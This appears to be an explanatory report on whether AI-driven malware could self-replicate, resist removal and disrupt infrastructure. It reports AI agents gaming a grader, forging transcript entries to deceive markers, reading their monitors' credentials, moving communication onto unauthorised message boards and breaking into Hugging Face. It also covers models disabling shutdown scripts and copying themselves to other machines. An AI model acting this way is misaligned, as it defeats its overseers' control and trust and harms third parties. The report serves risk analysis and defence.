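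The winner, Mayhem, earned its developers $2 million, although it malfunctioned for part of the final and won on the lead it had already built up. The contest is a limited precedent for malware. The programs ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had created for it, and the machines patched software that the organisers had given them, which is easier than patching the software they themselves ran on.

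Language models have made automatic repair much more practical. Defenders now use them to write patches, and malware could use them to repair itself. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues rewrote parts of its own program, although nobody was exploiting a flaw in it at the time. A worm would also have to get each repair to its other copies. If copies accept changes from one another, defenders can try to send them a harmful change. Conficker checked that its updates were genuine for this reason.

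An ordinary worm can replace lost copies without AI, by reinfecting machines that somebody has cleaned but not patched. Suppose each copy makes an average of *b* new copies a day, and defenders remove a share *c* of all copies each day. Starting from *N* copies, there will be *N*(1 + *b* − *c*)<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* days. If 1,000 copies each make a new one every ten days and defenders remove 5% a day, there will be about 4,300 after a month. If defenders remove 20% a day, about 40 will be left. AI-driven malware could raise *b* above *c* by finding a different way back into machines that their owners have cleaned and patched.

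In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents, which were not hostile malware, came fairly close to repairing a loss. They had been using a software store inside their test environment as an unauthorised message board. Staff cleared it on 6 July without realising how important it was, and the agents had another by 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the board as wiped and rebuilt.

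"Rebuilt" is a little misleading, because these were new agents in tests that had started on 7 July. But according to OpenAI, its model had gone through training during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. The staff had removed the board but not the habit that produced it. For a defender, the effect is much the same as self-repair, because what was removed is back two days later.

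### Taking down botnets

For about twenty years, police and security companies have been fighting botnets, which are networks of infected machines that attackers control as a group. The record of that fight is the best evidence of how malware survives serious attempts to remove it.

In January 2021, police forces from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers. In April, they sent those machines an update that removed the malware. By November, Emotet's operators had rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, another botnet.

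The TrickBot botnet shrank but kept working after a takedown attempt in October 2020. Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, including many that the operators had added as replacements during the operation.

GameOver Zeus was harder to attack because its infected machines passed instructions to one another and did not need a central server. The FBI and its partners still took it over in 2014, through a large international operation that got the infected machines to connect to computers the authorities controlled. Even without a central server, the machines in a network need some way to find one another, and defenders can interfere with that.

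In each of these cases, people made the repairs. Emotet's operators took ten months to return, and could do so only because some of them were still free. Arresting the operators is therefore one of the more lasting remedies for a botnet. It would work less well against malware that could rebuild its own network, but nobody has reported malware that can do this.

### The provider's off-switch

Malware that relies on a hosted model has a weakness that GameOver Zeus did not have, because the provider can close the account. But the provider must first notice the malware and then find all the accounts. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign after detecting it, and banned accounts as it identified them. Attackers can also open new accounts or use stolen ones, as criminals were doing in 2026. Closing accounts therefore disrupts an operation much as seizing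 a command server does, but a determined operator recovers.

Malware that uses an open-weight model can still lose access to it if another company hosts the model. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google linked to Russian military intelligence, used an open-weight model through Hugging Face's hosting service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. If the attackers had run the model on their own servers, defenders would have had to find and seize those servers. If it had run on the victims' machines, defenders could not have stopped it by cutting off access or seizing a single server.

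Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's attempt to use hosted models to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

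Hugging Face now advises organisations to prepare a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident occurs. Its experience complicates any proposal to restrict open-weight models so that providers can still shut models off, because the restriction would have hurt the victim in this case. The attacker was using a model whose developer had removed most of its safeguards for testing.

### Copies that need no provider

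Malware that can't rely on a provider's model has to carry its own. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy a model to another machine, at first by testing one part of the process at a time. In a study by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model that already had access to a second machine copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Black and colleagues divided replication into 20 types of task and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at 15 of them when allowed ten attempts. Neither study required the model to break into another machine.

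In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested the steps together by requiring an agent to break into another machine and leave a working copy of a model running there. The table gives results for four of the ten models they tested. Their success rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part, so the last column gives the rates with those runs included.

| Model in charge of the attack | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
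|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An open-weight model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | An open-weight model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |

In the test behind the 81% rate that made headlines, Claude installed another developer's model because Anthropic keeps Claude's files private, so the result does not show that Claude can copy itself. The open-weight Qwen models did copy themselves, but at lower rates. The rates without refusals are more useful for judging malware, because an attacker can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

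The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but left a working copy in only 19%.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started the smaller Qwen model on one rented machine with a single instruction, and it spread to three others in turn. The four machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy still worked. Each copy ran entirely on its own machine, so no provider could have cut it off.

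That was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed, so the decline may reflect harder targets more than weaker copies. At 6%, a copy would have to attack an average of about 17 suitable machines to copy itself once (1 ÷ 0.06), and each failure could alert someone.

Every target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The researchers also gave each machine a data-centre chip powerful enough to run the model, and arranged for each copy to find the next target without searching. Outside the laboratory, a copy would have to find one of the few machines with such chips, unless it used a smaller model, like those Zhou and Freeman tested, that could run on weaker hardware.

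Bandwidth is another limit. The largest of the models is 119 gigabytes, compared with 376 bytes for the SQL Slammer worm. Copying it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, and about 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a common upload speed for a home or small office.

A transfer of that size is also visible to anyone monitoring the network. In some runs the agent worked out that the model's files were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face. The attacker then doesn't have to move the files between victims, but defenders can look for suspicious downloads from Hugging Face or block them.

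If an AI-driven worm did overcome these limits, defenders would have trouble finding the last copies. Suppose they have a 99% chance of finding any one copy. With ten copies, they have a 90% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about one in 23,000, and they should expect to miss ten. This assumes that each search is independent, which overstates the malware's chance of surviving, because a method that finds one copy usually finds others like it. Ordinary worms pose the same problem, and Conficker was still turning up on neglected machines years after its operators had abandoned it. Those copies did little harm, but a surviving copy that could still reason might do more if its machine could run the model.

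### Models that act to avoid being stopped

A worm can be hard to remove even if it does nothing to protect itself. Some researchers have separately asked whether an AI model would interfere when people try to switch it off.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, the organisation behind the replication study, published the best-known tests of whether models resist shutdown in 2025. They gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. The models could let this happen or disable the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 disabled it in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. The researchers later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The results differed greatly between models and changed with the wording of the instructions. In the most extreme case, a model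 interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

Critics think the set-up produces much of the behaviour. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the model had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had no way of knowing which mattered more. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the OpenAI models they tested complied every time. They were probably right about the early results, but their explanation works less well for the 97%. It is also not very reassuring, because people often give agents instructions without saying which takes priority.

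The tests were also contrived because the off-switch was a file on a computer that the model controlled, and a careful operator would put it somewhere else. Air and colleagues cite two studies with a similar problem, in which the researchers gave the models both a motive to copy themselves and the means to do it. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their own files to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure in a simulated job and gave them access to a group of servers, and more than half of the models tried to replicate.

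These results matter less for deliberate attacks than they might seem to, because an attacker can instruct malware to resist removal, and malware developers have been writing ordinary code for that purpose for decades. A model's own tendency to resist matters mainly in accidents, and a large one occurred in the summer of 2026.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

Early reports of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face said that OpenAI's escaped test agents were looking for the answers to their hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, because they expected it to check for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

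| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected system and testing resumes |
| 9 July | The first of the actions that Hugging Face later recovered takes place |
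| 11 July | The agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at about the same time, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test |
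| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached anyone else, but no one at the company connected the warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the staff who answered the June alert traced it to agents using their message board to move through the network, but let the test continue. After the July outage, OpenAI investigated properly and closed the flaw that the agents had used to gain administrator access. But it admits that the people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents were using it for.

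Hugging Face responded better, although it had less information. Its software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of several alerts revealed the break-in. The agents ran their first commands on its servers on a Saturday afternoon, and their last recorded action came less than two days later, on the Monday. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

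Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from those four and a half days. Forlini reported that most of them failed. A human intruder with that record would probably have given up, but the agents could replace a failed approach almost immediately. The damage was fairly limited. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to their test. They also took credentials and, by OpenAI's count, downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code.

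Most of the attackers had already stopped when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. METR identified eleven agents as the main coordinators, and all of them had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Activity fell sharply, and no new coordinators restored it before the cut-off.

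The remaining agents' behaviour is some of the best evidence available on shutdown resistance outside a purpose-built test. METR describes how three of them reacted when they lost access. One considered obtaining a new credential but decided to wait. Another assumed the server was overloaded and also waited. A third told the others that the credential no longer worked. None seems to have understood that a defender had locked it out, and none resisted.

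Three examples from about 1,300 transcripts do not show how common this behaviour was, and none of these agents had led the attack. Still, METR found other signs that the agents gave little priority to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results would help the others, and recruiting agents pressured those with little time left. The agent that founded the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer that could run for longer. The project continued after the agents working on it had stopped, though none of them tried to keep running. This persistence is closer to a botnet's resistance to shutdown than to the self-preservation that shutdown tests are designed to detect.

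The agents put much more effort into hiding what they had done. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious trials. The agents tried to deceive the automatic marker but made little effort to deceive people. OpenAI says no such attempt altered the records that its markers and monitors rely on, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered output in the transcripts it received. Whatever the explanation, defenders who use an agent's records to decide when to stop it have reason to worry. Axios also reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool.

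After the agents were locked out of Hugging Face, they continued to work their way into OpenAI's systems until 19 July. On that day an agent built on a different model, in a separate test, came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new credentials at any time. Cleaning up after such an intrusion means finding everything a later intruder could use, as well as everything still running.

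OpenAI was in the best possible position to shut the agents down, because it owned the computers their model ran on and could end the tests from outside. It still needed several days. According to OpenAI, staff blocked the test on 20 July and by 23 July believed they had shut down every use of that family of models. On 29 July they found one more version running, which was in light use and had been left out of the count. It was not an escaped copy. OpenAI had overlooked a model on its own computers for six days, and searching thousands of strangers' computers would be much harder.

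Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out. The Morris worm was much harder to stop because it copied itself to other people's machines and continued from there. OpenAI's agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but the model that directed them stayed at OpenAI, where someone could shut it off.

METR's investigation has limits that affect these conclusions. It covered events only up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, though METR reports that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could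 not rule out that it had misled them.

### If copies had spread across the internet

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing a loss of control over AI but very little about what to do after it happens. He proposes separate plans for response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (ensuring that infrastructure and institutions can withstand what the response fails to stop).

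*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, is one of the few studies of how to respond to such an AI. It assumes that a hostile AI has already spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and considers three measures that a government might take quickly and without waiting for others. According to Deep News' summary of the study, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the measures is reliable and all could do enormous harm.

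The most drastic way to shut down the malware is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. Even if they did not, the pulse would cut off electricity to hospitals and water companies, causing much of the damage that people fear from the malware.

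Governments could instead try to shut down the internet. Deep News reports that a complete shutdown is close to impossible, because the internet is many separate networks with no central control, and that an attempt would be ruinous for the economy. A shutdown would stop copies from spreading or communicating while it lasted, but it would not remove them. The copies in the Palisade experiment needed nothing from outside once they were running, so copies like them could keep running on their machines until the connection came back. Shutting down part of the internet for a short time is more feasible and might give defenders time to patch.

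The remaining option is to release a specialised AI to hunt down the hostile one. A small precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. But Welchia's traffic overloaded networks, and organisations had to clean it up as well. An AI hunter would need to be at least as good as its target at getting into other people's computers, and its operators would have to be sure they could stop it afterwards. Of the three options, it is still the one that governments could most usefully develop in advance, since they could test it on isolated networks and use it only on machines whose owners had agreed.

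All these measures depend on a government knowing what it is dealing with. RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on it. In the real case that July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion without being able to name the attacker. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. The two companies needed three more days, and a comparison of stolen credentials, to establish that the attacker was OpenAI. Schneier wrote that the same events would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

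## Whether it could disable power, water and government systems

No public case shows AI shutting down a power station or waterworks by itself. Attackers have used AI to break into government agencies' systems and a water utility's office network, and in laboratory tests AI agents have moved industrial equipment. AI is making it easier to reach the computers that run a plant, but to cause a long outage, an attacker must also understand the plant and stop its staff from restoring service.

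### Offices and control rooms

A typical water company has an office network for email, bills and payroll, and an operational technology network that runs the plant. Sensors measure pressure and water levels, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) use the readings to control pumps and valves. Staff watch the readings on screens and can overrule the controllers. Many plants also have separate safety equipment that stops a process if the pressure or temperature gets too high.

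The office and control networks usually connect somewhere, because managers want production figures and suppliers want to maintain equipment remotely. An intruder who starts in the office network has to get through that connection, work out what the controllers do, and cause harm that the safety equipment and staff can't quickly undo.

As a made-up example, suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of getting into the office network, a 30% chance of then reaching the controllers, a 30% chance of working out what to do with them and a 50% chance of causing lasting harm. The chance of doing all four is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3.6%. If AI made the first step certain, the total would rise only to 4.5%. If it raised every step to 90%, the total would be 66%. A rise in office break-ins therefore need not cause a similar rise in blackouts, but AI that improved every step would be much more dangerous.

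An attack on an operator's office computers can still stop a service. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about five days. Government departments are more exposed because most of them run on office networks. An intruder can do serious harm by stealing citizens' records or wiping a ministry's computers, without understanding any machinery.

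### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and layout, and they reportedly tested the worm on similar centrifuges. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

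Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent for the weapon that Dubber and Lazar fear. The control systems at the Natanz plant had no internet connection, so the worm had to act without further instructions. It was conventional malware, however, and its developers had to supply all its information about the plant. It spread to about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with Natanz, but did no known physical damage elsewhere because it targeted one particular arrangement of equipment. The developers also set it to stop spreading in June 2012. An AI-driven version that could adapt to other plants would be more useful to an attacker, but it would lack the narrow targeting that made Stuxnet fairly harmless outside Natanz.

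### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' computer networks for at least six months. The attackers switched off substations themselves, using the companies' own control systems. They also wiped computers and jammed a telephone line for reporting faults. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for months afterwards.

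The attack of 17 December 2016 was more automated. Malware sent its own commands to the switches at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and the city lost about a fifth of its power. The attackers had again spent months preparing. Staff restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour, so the outage was shorter than the one caused by the earlier, less advanced attack.

Joe Slowik, a specialist in industrial security, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the equipment that protects power lines, so that staff would damage the grid when they switched it back on. That part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake. AI might help an attacker find such a mistake, but the attacker would still need similar equipment, or a very good simulation of it, to discover that anything was wrong.

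### What an attacker needs to know

AI has already made industrial equipment easier to learn about. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before attacking it. A language model can now explain a controller to someone who has never seen one.

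The manual describes the controller but not the plant around it. It does not show which pump a particular controller runs, or whether another pump will start if that one stops. The plant's engineers know this and keep drawings and maintenance records that show it, often on the office network. AI can search thousands of stolen documents quickly, so breaking into that network may be more useful to an attacker than it was in 2015, when people had to do the reading.

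Safety equipment is another obstacle. In 2017, attackers used malware to interfere with the safety equipment at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware apparently caused an error, and the equipment shut the plant down as designed. The plant lost production, but the shutdown exposed the intruders before they could cause an explosion or a leak.

The equipment itself gives more cause for concern. Industrial computers often stay in use for decades, and many operators are short of staff and money. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that patching can interrupt a service people need. Some devices also react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack can disrupt them. AI-driven malware could therefore be dangerous even if it is clumsy. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm failed in more than half its attempts to take over a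 machine, but in an old waterworks some of those failures might have stopped a pump.

Many operators don't know that outsiders can reach their controllers, because a contractor set up the connection, according to Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Operators also buy from the same few suppliers. Siemens S7 controllers, the family Stuxnet attacked at Natanz, are used in energy, water, food and chemical plants. An attacker who learns to break into one model can try the same method in several industries, but still has to learn what the controller does at each plant.

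In February 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt the systems that control physical equipment in a crisis. China denied involvement. A group that can get in without AI could still use it to study many more of the networks it has entered.

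### Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps, some in ordinary computer systems and the rest in the control system behind them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage.

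AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, the same model with further development, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI published this result about a month after the first one, in which the industrial part had not been completed. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, but three successes show that an AI agent can get from an ordinary network to a simulated control system and complete an attack there.

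AISI's test was easier than a real attack would be. The range was small, the agents began with access to the network, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. As in the company-network test that Hutchins cited, there were no defenders and the models could process only a limited amount of text.

AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks that models can reliably complete. In February it found that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about a sixfold increase per year. Its earlier estimate was a doubling every eight months, or about threefold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These are narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and AISI warns that they cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

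The newest results are for a range called Zero Energy. Despite the name, Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network, not an industrial one. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier company range, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse.

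GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A model with a 78% success rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the true rate on this range is probably at least 78%. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Hutchins had put the cost of a success on the easier company range at $8,000 or more. His argument that criminals would find people cheaper now looks weak, although the $50 figure comes from one fast run and isn't an average.

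Thesis9 also points out that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against defenders who respond. But it weakens the claim that AI agents succeed only on networks with deliberately planted weaknesses. The result is more worrying for government departments than for power stations, because a ministry's network resembles Zero Energy much more than a turbine hall does.

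### Tests on industrial equipment

The consultancy Booz Allen has gone beyond simulation by testing AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reported in October that the models had met every objective in eight scenarios. They got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, found other routes when blocked, and moved the equipment. This is the most direct evidence that AI can use a computer network to control machinery. But Booz Allen sells security services and chose both the equipment and the objectives. Moving equipment is also much easier than keeping a city's water off for a week.

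Frenos tested whether models could plan an attack, without asking them to carry it out. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them for the steps to reach a goal. In all, it made 2,520 attempts to get a complete plan.

| Models tested by Frenos | Share of attempts that produced a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
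| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell why some advanced models did much worse than others. Refusals might explain part of the gap. The open-weight models' scores matter most for judging malware that no provider can switch off, and the best was well below 90%. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used fairly simple software to guide the models and that better software could have improved the scores.

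A plan may still fail at a real plant. If Slowik is right, the 2016 attackers in Ukraine made one mistake that spoiled the most harmful part of theirs. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported separate tests in which Claude helped to develop attacks on PLCs of the kind that water utilities use. The expertise needed to attack a single device is becoming easier to get. None of these tests measured whether AI could keep a whole utility shut down while its staff tried to restore it.

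### Intrusions into utilities and governments

Attackers have reached real utilities and government systems in 2026, but they have done much less damage than their access might suggest.

| Target | What the attackers reached | Known effect | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (January) | The office network | Theft of data | Did most of the technical work for a human attacker |
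| Water utilities in at least 12 American states (summer) | Controllers at some utilities | Changes in water pressure and advice to boil water in some towns | Unclear |
| British power plant (reported in August) | Unknown | Four-day shutdown | None reported |
| Unclassified CIA system (reported in November) | A system for publicly available intelligence | Unknown | None reported |

The Mexican case provides the best evidence about AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an unidentified attacker ran a campaign against nine federal, state and municipal agencies and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. *AI in the Breach*, a study by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the part of the campaign aimed at the water utility. The attacker used Claude to break in and explore, and OpenAI's models to analyse the collected data.

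While exploring the office network, Claude found a server connected to the utility's control systems, though nobody had told it to look for one. It correctly identified the server as important and tried to log in, but an ordinary login was enough to keep it out. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls by another route. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and little knowledge of them. This is worrying because someone who set out to steal data could end up reaching the pump controls at an AI agent's suggestion.

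The only new thing Dragos saw was how fast the AI used known techniques. It added that AI disrupting infrastructure by itself was "not currently observed" in real attacks. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would probably gain from a more frightening conclusion, which makes this one easier to believe. But it published its findings before the summer's attacks on American water utilities.

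By early August, dozens of those utilities had reported intrusions aimed at their PLCs, and officials suspected Iranian hackers. Two weeks later, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write programs that exploited known weaknesses in Siemens controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly exploring, testing their tools and preparing to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also distinguished this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

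The public evidence does not show that AI changed the water pressure in American towns. The agencies described AI-written programs aimed at a type of controller that was also involved in the water attacks, but did not say that those programs caused the pressure changes. Even if they did, this was not AI-driven malware, because people chose the targets and the AI wrote the programs beforehand.

Proctor told Greig that the exploration was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. That claim fits the 2015 attack in Ukraine, where attackers who had spent months inside the networks turned off the power using only the existing controls. It fits Stuxnet and the 2016 attack less well, because the physical part of both required a great deal of engineering. A brief interruption may well be easy to cause once an attacker has access, but lasting damage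 has been difficult.

The *Telegraph*, which reported the attack on the British power plant, blamed hackers backed by Iran and said the country's wider electricity supply was unaffected. Sabin notes that the type of plant and the devices involved are unknown. It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant or its operators shut it down as a precaution. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind this attack and the ones on American water systems.

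### The outages of November 2026

The outages that alarmed Americans most in 2026 were apparently accidents. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a week in which one large organisation after another lost important systems.

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and other office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer |
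| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which halted flights nationwide for more than four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | Some JPMorgan Chase banking services | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified information | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to patching |

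The halt to flights was the longest nationwide one in 25 years. The government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said much the same. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

AI contributed indirectly to the NSA's trouble by helping to find flaws in the programming language PHP, which led to urgent patching in October. Some systems did not restart properly after the patching, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. McMillan (2026), in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, writes that the flood of AI-driven attacks and urgent patches has made the two hard to tell apart. A patch that goes wrong can look like an attack to the people it locks out, and both are now more common. Several outages in one week may also share a cause, such as a rush to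 patch, without anyone having planned them.

Evidence that seems to point strongly to an attack can mislead investigators. Suppose attackers cause one in 50 major outages, and a suspicious login comes shortly before 80% of attacks and 10% of accidents. Out of 1,000 outages, 20 would be attacks, and 16 of those would follow a suspicious login. The other 980 would be accidents, and 98 of those would also follow one. An outage that followed a suspicious login would therefore have only a 14% chance of being an attack (16 out of 114).

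People can also mistake an attack for an accident. Iranian engineers reportedly spent months looking for mechanical faults in the centrifuges that Stuxnet was damaging. One real intrusion did come to light in the same month as the outages, when a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press on 24 November that hackers had breached the unclassified CIA system. That breach interrupted no service that the public would notice, while the halt to flights disrupted travel across the country, apparently without any attacker.

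The risk is greatest if a government has to decide quickly whether to retaliate. Even with full access to its own systems, Microsoft needed time to trace its failure to a fix it had begun installing months earlier. An automatic "dead hand" of the kind Dubber and Lazar describe would have to determine within minutes whether an air traffic network had gone silent because of an act of war or a faulty router.

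## Which defences work against an attacker that adapts

The defences that work best against an attacker that adapts limit what it can reach and how long an outage lasts. Patching and detecting known malware become somewhat less effective, because both depend on knowing how the attack will work. The evidence is mostly indirect, since nobody appears to have published a test of an AI-driven worm on a well-defended network.

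National cyber agencies have largely responded to AI by repeating older advice more urgently. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, says that effective security controls remain the best defence as AI uncovers more flaws, and that organisations should check that they can detect and contain an intruder.

### Exposure and patching

Taking a machine off the public internet protects it even from attacks on flaws that nobody has discovered yet, because the attacker can't reach the machine to exploit them. An attacker that adapts has to find another way in. In 2017, properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out of NHS trusts that had not patched. The main drawback is inconvenience. A contractor who used to adjust a pump from home may have to drive to it, and the operator first has to find connections it may not know about.

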